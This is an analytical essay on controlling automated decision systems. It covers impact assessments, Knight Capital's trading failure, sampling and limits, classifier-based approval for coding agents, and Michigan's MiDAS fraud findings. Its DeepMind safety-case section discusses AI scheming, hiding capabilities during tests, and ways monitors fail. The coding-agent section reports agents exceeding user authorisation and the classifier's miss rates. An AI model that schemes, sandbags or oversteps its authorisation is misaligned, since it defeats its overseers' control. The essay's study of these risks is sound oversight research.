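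It makes sense to let the people building a system write its impact assessment and have someone who doesn't depend on them check it. Supporters of self-assessment can argue that the builders know the system best and can change it most easily, while an outsider who arrives just before launch may find a fault that would take months to correct. Self-assessment also leaves a document that a court can examine later, but that may be after the system has been used on many people. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's data protection assessment for live facial recognition had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights. By then the police had already scanned many people's faces, and the court examined the assessment only because someone brought a case.

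Critics also say that assessments turn into box-ticking. An older version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, with about 80 questions, listed a completion time of at least 35 minutes, or about 26 seconds per question. That minimum excludes preparation, which can take far longer. The current instructions recommend a team with several kinds of expertise and list information to collect beforehand, and departments must be ready to provide documents that support their answers.

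Whether officials can complete an assessment without examining the system depends largely on the questions. They can answer "Do you have a process for checking accuracy?" without running the system, but they can't answer "What percentage of qualified seasonal workers did the system refuse in testing?" unless they have tested it on seasonal workers. The second kind of question would have been far more useful in Robodebt, provided that officials answered honestly. A form can't prevent officials from misleading their colleagues, but a false number in a published assessment is easier to disprove than a vague assurance.

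Consultation is often the weakest step. It accounts for 10 of the 77 mitigation points in Canada's questionnaire, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn the other 67 (87%) and receive the full 15% deduction. The Government of Canada (2025) recommends including people from affected groups in consultations on peer review at Levels II to IV, but only "where possible". The GDPR similarly calls for organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate".

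There are practical reasons for such cautious wording. Consultation takes time, the people who attend may not be typical of those affected, and few benefit recipients can judge a statistical model. But recipients know better than the designers do whether their hours change every week or the city's letters go to old addresses, and the city needs this information. Requiring the city to answer each serious objection in writing would at least make it harder to hold a meeting and ignore what people said.

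### Evidence first, then public approval

Green would change who makes the final decision about using an algorithm. His proposal, institutional oversight, has two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must justify this in writing. It has to show that the algorithm suits the task, is trustworthy, respects fundamental rights and improves human decisions. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it also needs evidence that this kind of review works. If the evidence is insufficient, the agency may not use the algorithm, even if a person oversees it.

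In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot start using the system until the justification has been democratically reviewed and approved. The city in the housing example would have to test its caseworkers with planted errors and publish how many they caught. If they missed half, the city couldn't answer concerns about wrongful refusals just by promising that a caseworker would look at each refusal. This process is stricter than Canada's, in which the public can read an assessment but has no vote on the system.

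Green does not want governments to stop using algorithms or dismiss their reviewers. The main difficulty with his proposal is that public approval protects unpopular groups badly. Many voters might accept some false accusations of benefit fraud if they expected the system to save money. The first stage therefore has to include limits that a majority can't waive, and Green's requirement to respect fundamental rights provides some of them. Approval also takes time, so the agency needs a rule that requires a new vote for significant changes, such as a new way of calculating income, but not for minor ones, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a letter.

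### Safety cases

Green asks agencies for a reasoned justification, and engineers in fields such as nuclear power have a format for this, called a safety case. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. A single false claim can invalidate the conclusion, however strong the evidence for the others, whereas a questionnaire adds up points, so good answers can make up for bad ones.

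In 2025 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case whose main claim was that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. This claim follows from two premises. The first is that a model needs two abilities to cause severe harm this way: stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The second, which DeepMind supported with tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them.

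*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised its clarity and the decision to publish the tests, but found that neither branch of the argument had enough support.

DeepMind justified the first branch by analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers looked for cases in which severe harm had not required such skill. In two of these, a single accepted software change was enough. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012,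 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The Knight Capital example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold they set for severe financial harm. Both cases were also accidents. Still, if ordinary checks let through an honest mistake of that size, they could also let through a deliberate change that looked like one.

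The reviewers also wrote a "counter-case", an argument for the opposite conclusion, against DeepMind's reliance on human oversight. They objected that DeepMind had not specified what that oversight involved in practice. They also doubted the comparison with employees, because AI systems work faster and on a larger scale, many copies can make the same mistake, and their output may exceed what people can review. The people checking it may be affected by automation bias, alert fatigue or time pressure, or be manipulated by the model's outputs. The experiments on people who check AI output support this objection, although they don't show how well DeepMind's own staff would do.

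On the second branch, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was hiding its abilities during the tests. And developers deliberately improve some of the abilities whose absence is supposed to make the model safe. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it.

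None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, set out to find reasons against deployment, and couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had meant it only as research. Their review appeared in April 2026, ten months after the model's official documentation, too late to affect the original release. The work took about four person-months. Six reviewers working full time might have finished in about three weeks, early enough to affect the release if they had received the safety case beforehand.

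### When software assesses the risks

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has automated much of its own risk assessment. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90% of the company's product risk reviews. Until then, staff had examined planned changes for risks to privacy, minors and society. Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and the requirements it must meet before launch.

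In its defence, Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. The documents NPR had seen also included plans to automate reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automation had made the reviews more consistent.

The defence is reasonable for routine changes. If a human reviewer asks the same ten questions about every change to a button's colour, software can do the job just as well and leave the reviewer more time for difficult products. But a person or program first has to decide which changes are low-risk, and that is often the hardest part of the review. A product team that sees a new messaging feature as routine may not think of how adults could use it to contact children, so its answers on the form will omit that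 risk.

An organisation in Meta's position can check this by having people fully review a random sample of the changes the software cleared. As with a staged release, a small sample could miss rare mistakes. To recognise mistakes, the reviewers also need to examine the product itself and talk to the people who use it, because the questionnaire may leave out the fact that makes a change risky.

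## How can people control a running system without approving each action?

Once the bank puts its fraud filter into use, the filter makes a million decisions a day, and some will be wrong in ways that neither the designers nor the impact assessment predicted. Analysts can't read them all. They can, however, decide beforehand how much damage the filter may do, which cases it must hand over and what will alert them to a fault. Six kinds of control do this, and the bank might set them up as follows:

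| Control | What people set in advance | What triggers it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | At most 200 blocked payments an hour | The 201st block within an hour | Up to 200 wrongful blocks an hour stay within the limit |
| Automated check | A second program that looks for payees the customer has already confirmed | A block on a payment to such a payee | Both programs rely on the same wrong data |
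| Escalation | Transfers above 10,000 go to an analyst | A transfer of 10,001 | Nobody answers, or the money leaves first |
| Sampling | Analysts examine 100 random payments a day | The daily draw, whether or not anything looks wrong | A rare fault doesn't turn up in the sample |
| Monitoring of totals | An alert above 1,200 blocks a day | The daily count | Errors cancel out or grow slowly |
| Stopping or reversing | Who may switch the filter off, and what replaces it | A breached limit or a person's decision | The harm has already happened, or stopping causes harm itself |

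Hard limits and automated checks work even when a decision takes effect before a person could react. Reviewing samples and totals reveals mistakes only after they have happened. Someone also has to connect each control to something that can intervene, because an alert on a screen doesn't stop a payment. These connections matter a great deal in automated share trading, where computers send orders far faster than anyone could approve them.

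### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges until the full order was complete. On 1 August 2012 the router malfunctioned, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, investigated.

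The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter originally stopped Power Peg when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed code to replace Power Peg, for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused the marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the installation. Knight had installed the code in stages over several days, but this offered little protection, presumably because no orders used the code until the programme began.

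When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the marker reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept trading after the customers' orders were complete. Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

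No one could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but Knight had several other chances to prevent or stop them. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But these emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

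Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS. No program compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it.

The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to any system that could stop orders. Over the 45 minutes, Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit of $2 million could have stopped the router within about a second. A limit of $100 million could have stopped it in about 40 seconds, and Knight would have lost around $7 million if the loss had grown evenly.

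Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. Their monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy, and it didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them by heart. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the cause while the orders continued. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and Power Peg started there as well.

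*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) criticises earlier writing for not clearly separating human oversight from control. That difference cost Knight money, because people saw the problem almost at once but had no quick way to act on it. The SEC thinks a second technician who double-checked the installation could have prevented the incident. That check would have taken one person a short time before launch, which is good evidence for putting human effort into preparing a fast system.

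### What trading rules require

A rule against this kind of failure already applied to Knight. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like duplicates or have a suspect price or size. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and their chief executives must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

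Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that the firm had "processes" to comply. He didn't notice this wording and believed he was certifying that the controls themselves complied, as the rule required. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but didn't ask whether others could send wrong orders too.

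Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times as large, so trading firms have a strong reason of their own to keep such controls working. A benefits agency has less reason, because most of the harm from a wrongful refusal falls on the applicant.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) sets more detailed duties for firms in the European Union that trade by algorithm:

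| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before use | Test the program away from the live market, get approval from someone whom senior management has designated, and limit the program's orders, positions and markets |
| Before an order goes out | Block orders beyond set prices, values or volumes, limit the number of messages, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person restarts it |
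| During trading | Have the trader or an independent risk team watch in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Review the systems and their governance, and test whether they can handle twice the highest volume of the past six months |

At the rate it was trading, Knight would have made about 7,400 trades in the five seconds before an alert appeared, so automatic limits have to contain the damage until a person can respond. People still decide on exceptions. Before a firm can send an order that its limits have blocked, the risk team must verify it and a designated individual must authorise it.

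The EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how it expects firms to apply these rules in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing distinguishes between soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns traders but lets them override it, preferably by re-entering the order details so that they don't just click the warning away. Traders can't override a hard block, and changing its settings involves the risk and compliance teams. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of the small orders with the original order, a comparison that Knight lacked.

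Firms don't always run their controls well, even when binding rules require them. ESMA and national regulators examined firms' controls after a flash crash (a sudden, brief fall in prices) hit Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had built the required controls into their trading, but how they ran them varied and was "not always robust".

Hard limits also suit trading better than many other activities, because a program can check prices and quantities against a number almost instantly. No such number shows that refusing someone housing benefit is wrong. A city could limit its software to 800 refusals a week, which would contain a sudden malfunction, but the software could still wrongly refuse a seasonal worker without exceeding the limit. Hard limits mainly protect against errors that become large, so an organisation needs other ways to find small ones.

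### Random samples

Analysts can look for small errors by examining a random sample of the payments that the filter has handled. By the same arithmetic as for a staged release, if a fraction *p* of all decisions is faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 90% confidence of seeing a fault, the sample needs ln 0.1 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) cases, or roughly 2.3 ÷ *p*. Suppose the bank examines 100 of its million payments each day:

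| Share of payments with the fault | Random cases needed | Days at 100 cases a day | Faulty payments by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 230 | 3 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 24 | 24,000 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 231 | 23,100 |

Sampling finds common faults quickly but can miss rare ones for months. The number of faulty payments is much the same in the last three rows because a rarer fault affects fewer payments each day. That number depends mainly on the share of payments that analysts examine. If they examine one payment in 10,000, about 23,000 faulty payments go through before they have a 90% chance of having seen one. To reduce that number to 2,300, the bank would have to examine 1,000 payments a day, which would take about six analysts at two minutes per payment.

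When the sample size stays fixed, a fault therefore harms more people as the volume of decisions grows. If the bank's payments grew tenfold and it still examined 100 a day, its estimate would be as accurate as before, but a fault would affect ten times as many customers before an analyst saw it.

The formula also assumes that analysts recognise every fault in the cases they review. If they recognise only half, the bank needs about twice as many cases: 91 instead of 45 for a fault in 5% of cases, and 4,605 instead of 2,302 for a fault in 0.1%. Analysts should recognise more faults here than in live payments because nobody is waiting for an answer and they can phone the customer.

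Targeted samples make some rare faults much easier to find. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks 10% of payments by seasonal workers, who make 1% of all payments. The fault affects 0.1% of payments overall, so a sample from all customers needs 2,302 cases, while a sample from seasonal workers alone needs only 22. The bank has to suspect in advance that seasonal workers might be affected, so the groups listed in an impact assessment are useful here too. It should still check some payments from all customers, in case the fault affects a group nobody thought of.

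### Totals that look normal

Staff can also monitor the filter's overall results, such as how many payments it blocks each day. The bank's filter normally blocks about 1,000. If payments were independent, chance would typically move that number by about 32 either way, so 1,200 blocks in a day would be a clear sign that something had changed. Real numbers vary more because fraud comes in waves, so staff have to find out whether a spike comes from a fault in the filter or from more fraud.

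Some faults don't change the total number of blocked payments. If the filter starts to block 300 pensioners' payments by mistake and misses 300 frauds it used to stop, it still blocks 1,000 payments. The bank would be more likely to notice if it counted blocks by age group and tracked how many it later had to lift.

Staff can also miss gradual change. If they compare each week only with the one before, a 1% increase in blocked payments looks harmless, but after a year of such increases the filter blocks 68% more payments. ESMA warns of a related problem in trading, where a series of small adjustments can add up to a considerable change in a model's behaviour that nobody has tested. Staff would notice the increase much sooner if they also compared each week with the numbers at launch.

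### Handing over, stopping and undoing

An escalation rule has to specify what the system does while it waits for a person. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring whether the right cases trigger a handover, how long a person takes to acknowledge it and then to gain competent control, what information that person receives, and what the agent does during the delay. Suppose an agent issues 30 refunds a minute, and an alert warns that some are too large. A supervisor opens the alert after four minutes and needs another six to understand it. If the agent carries on, it issues 300 more refunds in those ten minutes. If it holds them, up to 300 customers wait for at most ten minutes, which is probably better.

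When a system seems to be malfunctioning, staff often want to understand the fault before they stop anything, as Knight's technicians did. Stopping first can be better, as a rough calculation shows. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of its malfunction. If an unnecessary stop would have cost $100,000, stopping a minute earlier was worthwhile once the chance of a real malfunction exceeded 1%. Staff can't do this calculation in an emergency, so managers should do it beforehand and tell them how likely a malfunction must be to justify a stop. Managers should also make clear that nobody will punish an unnecessary stop.

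Stopping a system is harder when people depend on it. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 payments that the filter blocks each day are real frauds. If the bank switches the filter off for a day, those 600 go through. The bank could return to last month's version instead, but only if someone has tested it with the rest of the current software. Knight made its situation worse by removing new code without realising what the old code would do. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorder in the market, and to test their emergency arrangements every year.

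The EU's emergency function cancels unfilled orders, but the firm keeps the shares it has already bought. The bank is in a better position because it can lift wrongful blocks. To do so, it needs a record of which version of the filter blocked which payments. It should also contact the affected customers, since many won't complain.

### Automated approval for coding agents

Software developers now use a similar combination of controls for coding agents. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent can read files and edit those within the project without prior approval, and a developer can later inspect and reverse the edits. Before the agent takes a riskier action, such as running a command or contacting an outside service, a second AI model called a classifier judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. If the classifier blocks the action, the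 agent must look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over. If no person is available, the program ends.

The threshold of three makes sense because harmless actions rarely lead to three blocks in a row. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier raised false alarms on about 40, or 0.4%. If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting one on each of three given harmless actions would be about six in 100 million. They aren't independent, since an agent may retry much the same action. Still, three blocks in a row suggest that the agent keeps trying something it shouldn't or that the classifier has misunderstood the task, and a person can find out which.

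The classifier had a low false alarm rate, but it missed 17%, or about nine, of the 52 real cases in a separate Anthropic test, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user asked to approve the action would have known that they had not agreed to it, provided they read the request.

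These error rates partly reflect a choice about how to weigh misses against false alarms. The classifier makes a quick decision, then re-examines any action it flagged. The quick decision alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but had a false alarm rate of 8.5%. If ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous, using the quick decision alone would catch about one more of the ten but raise about 800 more false alarms. Anthropic's design therefore makes sense if missing one dangerous action does less harm than about 800 false alarms, which may be true for a hobby project but not for a hospital's database.

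In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of manual and automated approval in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, judging how much harm the agent did and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated approval. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other level of severity that Anthropic examined.

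These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose 24 sessions of each kind contained serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 sessions with automated approval and only 381 with manual approval. The rates would be 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the number of harmful sessions was the same. The users who chose each mode may also have worked on different tasks, and all these figures come from the company that sells the product. In the earlier experiment, 1,053 testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. Together, the two results make it plausible that automated approval is safer than people who click through prompts. They provide little evidence about people who review carefully, and Anthropic itself recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

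### What experienced users do

Many users move away from approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic published these figures before it made automated approval the default.

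These users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that they still supervise the agent actively. That may be right, but someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and so has less need to interrupt. Some of the increase in interruptions would therefore occur even if experienced users paid no more attention than beginners. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which people interrupt more. The study didn't measure how many mistakes either group caught.

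To interrupt an agent, someone also has to be watching it. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes, and few developers would watch a screen for that long. The agent can help by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, although Anthropic notes that it may not have asked at the right moments.

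For users who supervise this way, the most important actions are those they can't reverse. In a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8%, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made this estimate, but it couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. If the estimate is roughly right, a company could let most actions run and hold the few irreversible ones for a person to approve.

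If each user decides how closely to supervise an agent, protection is uneven, because two colleagues may supervise the same risky action very differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports how much independence developers said they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Their answers varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. For software testing alone, 12% supervised the agent closely, while 13% let it plan independently. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a way for coding agents to adapt to their users, reports that many developers want strict oversight for some files and light oversight for others, and often discover what they want only after working with an agent for a while. A company can allow for these preferences and still set hard limits for everyone, for example on deleting customer data.

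### Who checks the checker?

People can test an automated checker by giving it actions they already know are dangerous and counting how many it misses. Naito's objection that such a checker needs checking itself therefore doesn't lead to an endless series of checkers. More test cases make the result more precise. If the classifier had missed 17% of 1,000 cases instead of 17% of 52, the plausible range would have been about 15% to 19%.

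Such tests can only include dangers that someone has thought of, so it helps to bring in outsiders. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack its classifier with artificial cases. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on cases that Anthropic had never seen. Across all of Apollo's cases, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because Apollo had designed the cases to be difficult.

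Shared blind spots are a more serious problem. If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If their errors overlap, up to 10% can. Anthropic's classifier is a Claude model checking another Claude model, so some overlap is likely. The comparison of flagged sessions has a similar weakness, since a model also graded the harm. If that model missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier, automated approval would look safer than it is.

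The most important limits should therefore be simple enough to apply without judgment. The bank can test its limit of 200 blocks an hour by trying to make the filter block 201 test payments within an hour. *Hedwig* similarly argues that the software around an agent should enforce its limits, so that they don't depend on how the model interprets an instruction.

Controls also need testing after launch. ESMA expects trading firms to test their controls before use, after major changes and after any incident that suggests a control isn't working, and to record how often each one triggers. A limit that hasn't triggered for a year may be well chosen, far too high or broken, and only a test can show which. The people who supervise trading must also be independent. ESMA doesn't regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, or an IT department as powerful enough to challenge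 them. By the same reasoning, a bank shouldn't let the team whose bonus depends on its fraud filter be the only one to test that filter.

Naito's objection is hardest to answer when nobody knows the right decision. Testers can plant a forged payment or a command that deletes a database because they know the correct response, but this method doesn't work when experts disagree about the answer, or when the work is so complex that staff no longer understand it well enough to recognise a mistake.

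## Which decisions still need a person every time?

Limits, samples and automated checks let some errors take effect before anyone notices them. That is acceptable when a newsletter goes to the wrong folder, but not when a family loses its income or a drone kills the wrong person. In the serious cases, it may be worth having a person make every decision, even though reviewers miss many errors.

### Five tests

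Severity is how badly a wrong decision hurts the people it affects, and reversibility is how much of that harm a later correction removes. An agency can refund money it wrongly took, but the refund doesn't bring back the flat a family lost in the meantime. The time available is how long a decision can wait before the delay causes harm, and volume is how many cases would need review. The last test is whether the right decision depends on facts or reasons that the system can't weigh, because nobody recorded them or because they require judgment, as when deciding whether a person meant to deceive.

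| | Spam filter | Loan refusal | Benefit fraud finding | Lethal force against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Usually slight | Moderate to high | High | Death |
| Reversibility | Nearly complete | Partial | Partial | None |
| Time available | Seconds | Days | Weeks | Seconds to days |
| Volume | Enormous | Large | Manageable | Usually manageable |
| Facts or reasons the system can't weigh | Rarely | Sometimes | Nearly always | Nearly always |
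| A person every time? | No | For borderline and disputed refusals | Yes | Yes |

The time and volume tests show whether a person can review each case, and the other tests show whether that review is worthwhile. When it is worthwhile but there are too many cases, an organisation can often choose to handle fewer. For example, an agency that can't examine every fraud accusation can make fewer accusations.

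A rough calculation shows how much the benefit of review varies across the cases in the table. If a fraction *e* of decisions is wrong, reviewers catch a fraction *c* of those errors, and each error does harm *H*, then one review prevents *e* × *c* × *H* of harm on average. Suppose 10% of an agency's fraud findings are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors, and each error does 2,000 worth of harm. One review then prevents 100 worth of harm, which justifies a cost of 50. If a spam filter misfiles one message in 1,000, reviewers catch 80% of those errors, and the average loss is 5, then one review prevents 0.004 worth of harm, far less than the cost of even ten seconds of a reviewer's time. The formula leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn, and there is no agreed value of *H* for a death.

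A provider that filters 100 million emails a day would need about 46,000 reviewers at ten seconds per message. Most people would also mind strangers reading their mail more than they would mind losing a newsletter. A spam folder is a better protection because recipients can check it themselves and know which messages matter. Someone may still find a job offer there after the deadline, but a reviewer might not have known that the recipient was expecting it.

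Loan refusals are harder to classify. If an applicant earns less than the lender's published minimum, a reviewer will usually reach the same answer as the software. If the software refuses an applicant because she missed three payments, a loan officer who talks to her can find out that she was in hospital at the time and judge whether she is likely to miss more. A lender could therefore let software approve loans and issue the clear refusals, and have an officer decide the cases near the threshold and any refusal the applicant disputes.

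### The argument for a human decision

Some people go further and argue that everyone has a right to a human decision on serious matters, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

One reason for human review is individual justice, the idea that a decision should rest on a person's own circumstances. Suppose 95 out of 100 applicants with the same financial record would stop repaying their loans. A lender that refuses all 100 is right 95 times, but it refuses the other five because of how similar people behave. A loan officer could ask each applicant what is different about her case. But loan officers generalise too, and less consistently than software, so this argument holds only if the officer looks for what is different, which takes more than twelve seconds.

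People also want to know the reasons for a decision, and want their reply to be able to change it. If a claimant explains that her employer paid her late, an official can change his mind, but a program with no field for late pay can't take it into account. A simple program can show exactly which rule it applied, though, while officials sometimes come up with their reasons after deciding. The claimant most needs someone who will listen to her reply and can act on it.

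Decisions about mercy also need a person. An official may agree that a rule applies and still decide not to enforce it, for example against a man who reported his wages two weeks late because his child was dying. Programmers can write an exception for bereavement, but mercy matters most in cases that nobody thought to list. Officials show mercy unevenly, though, since they may feel more sympathy for people who resemble them. They can also use their discretion harshly, as did the American judges in Green's survey who often departed from an algorithm's advice to keep people in jail. An agency could reduce that danger by letting officials depart from the rule only in the claimant's favour.

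These are good reasons to give people access to a human who can change the result, but they don't show that a human has to make the first decision.

### What an appeal can do

Opponents of a general right to a human decision can therefore propose that software decides first and that anyone who objects gets a prompt review by a person who can overturn the decision. Reviewers can then concentrate on disputed cases, where they are more likely to find an error and where the person affected can supply facts the system didn't have.

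Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 applications a year, 500 of them wrongly, and its staff have 2,000 hours for review. If they spend 12 minutes on every refusal and catch 40% of the errors, they correct 200. Now suppose they review only appeals, and 300 of the 500 wrongly refused people appeal, along with 700 others. The staff can then spend two hours on each appeal. With that much time and the applicants' own evidence, they might catch 90% of the 300 errors and correct 270.

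At the same 90% catch rate, appeals correct more errors than the quick review only if at least 223 of the 500 wrongly refused people appeal. If only 50 do, staff correct 45 errors and the other 455 people remain wrongly refused.

Someone with a good case might still not appeal. The letter may have gone to an old address, or she may be too ill to deal with it, read the language poorly, or assume that the computer is right. People in this position often have the least money to fall back on, so a system that relies on appeals to catch errors may miss the people whom errors hurt most.

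An agency can make appeals work better by collecting money only after the deadline has passed and any appeal is over. It can also confirm that people received its letter, review a random sample of cases that nobody appealed, and correct every similar case when an appeal exposes a faulty rule. These steps don't help when a weapon has killed someone, because an appeal cannot reverse the death.

### Michigan's fraud findings

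The US state of Michigan gave people a right to appeal but did little of this. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and impose penalties.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* uses court documents and interviews with attorneys to reconstruct how MiDAS charged people with fraud. The system searched the records of employers and claimants for signs of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the claimant's electronic mailbox on the benefits website, which many people no longer had a reason to check, and gave them ten days to answer. Next, the claimant got a letter with a fraud charge and had 30 days to appeal. After the 30 days, the system began taking money from wages and tax refunds. In most cases, no human reviewed any of these steps.

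The penalty was 400% of the overpayment. Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed people at the University of Michigan, said in WDET's *Hundreds Still Awaiting Vindication After Being Accused of Unemployment Fraud* (2017) that someone who had received $100 too much had to repay the $100 and pay a further $400.

A small difference between two records could be enough to trigger a fraud finding. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while she collected benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her income every week, so she divided each payment by two. The employer had reported what she actually earned in each week. The figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the difference as fraud. She won her case after a year and a half, and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

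The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in August 2015 and later went back over the old ones. By January 2017 it had reviewed 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017), and had found an error rate of 93%. People still quote that number for the whole system, but it covers only part of the cases. The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which separates findings that the computer made alone from those that it started and then passed to an investigator:

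| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that nobody had appealed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that the agency reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The reversal rate was about half as high where an investigator had taken part. Some of that difference may be due to the cases themselves, because the agency didn't divide them at random. For example, if MiDAS sent investigators the cases in which a claimant had answered the questionnaire, the investigators started with more evidence. The agency was also reviewing its own work, and its numbers changed. In May 2017 it counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement, over 5,000 more than it counted in August.

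A 44% reversal rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains much of it. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Australia's Robodebt scheme involved the same kind of mistake. Investigators who accepted the averages would have reached the same false result as the computer. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, which a phone call before the accusation might also have produced.

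Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. In most reversals, the agency concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. Software can detect a possible overpayment by comparing two numbers, but the numbers don't show whether someone lied, misread the form or divided a pay cheque by two. Michigan could have used MiDAS to flag the mismatch and had a person who had spoken to the claimant decide whether it was fraud.

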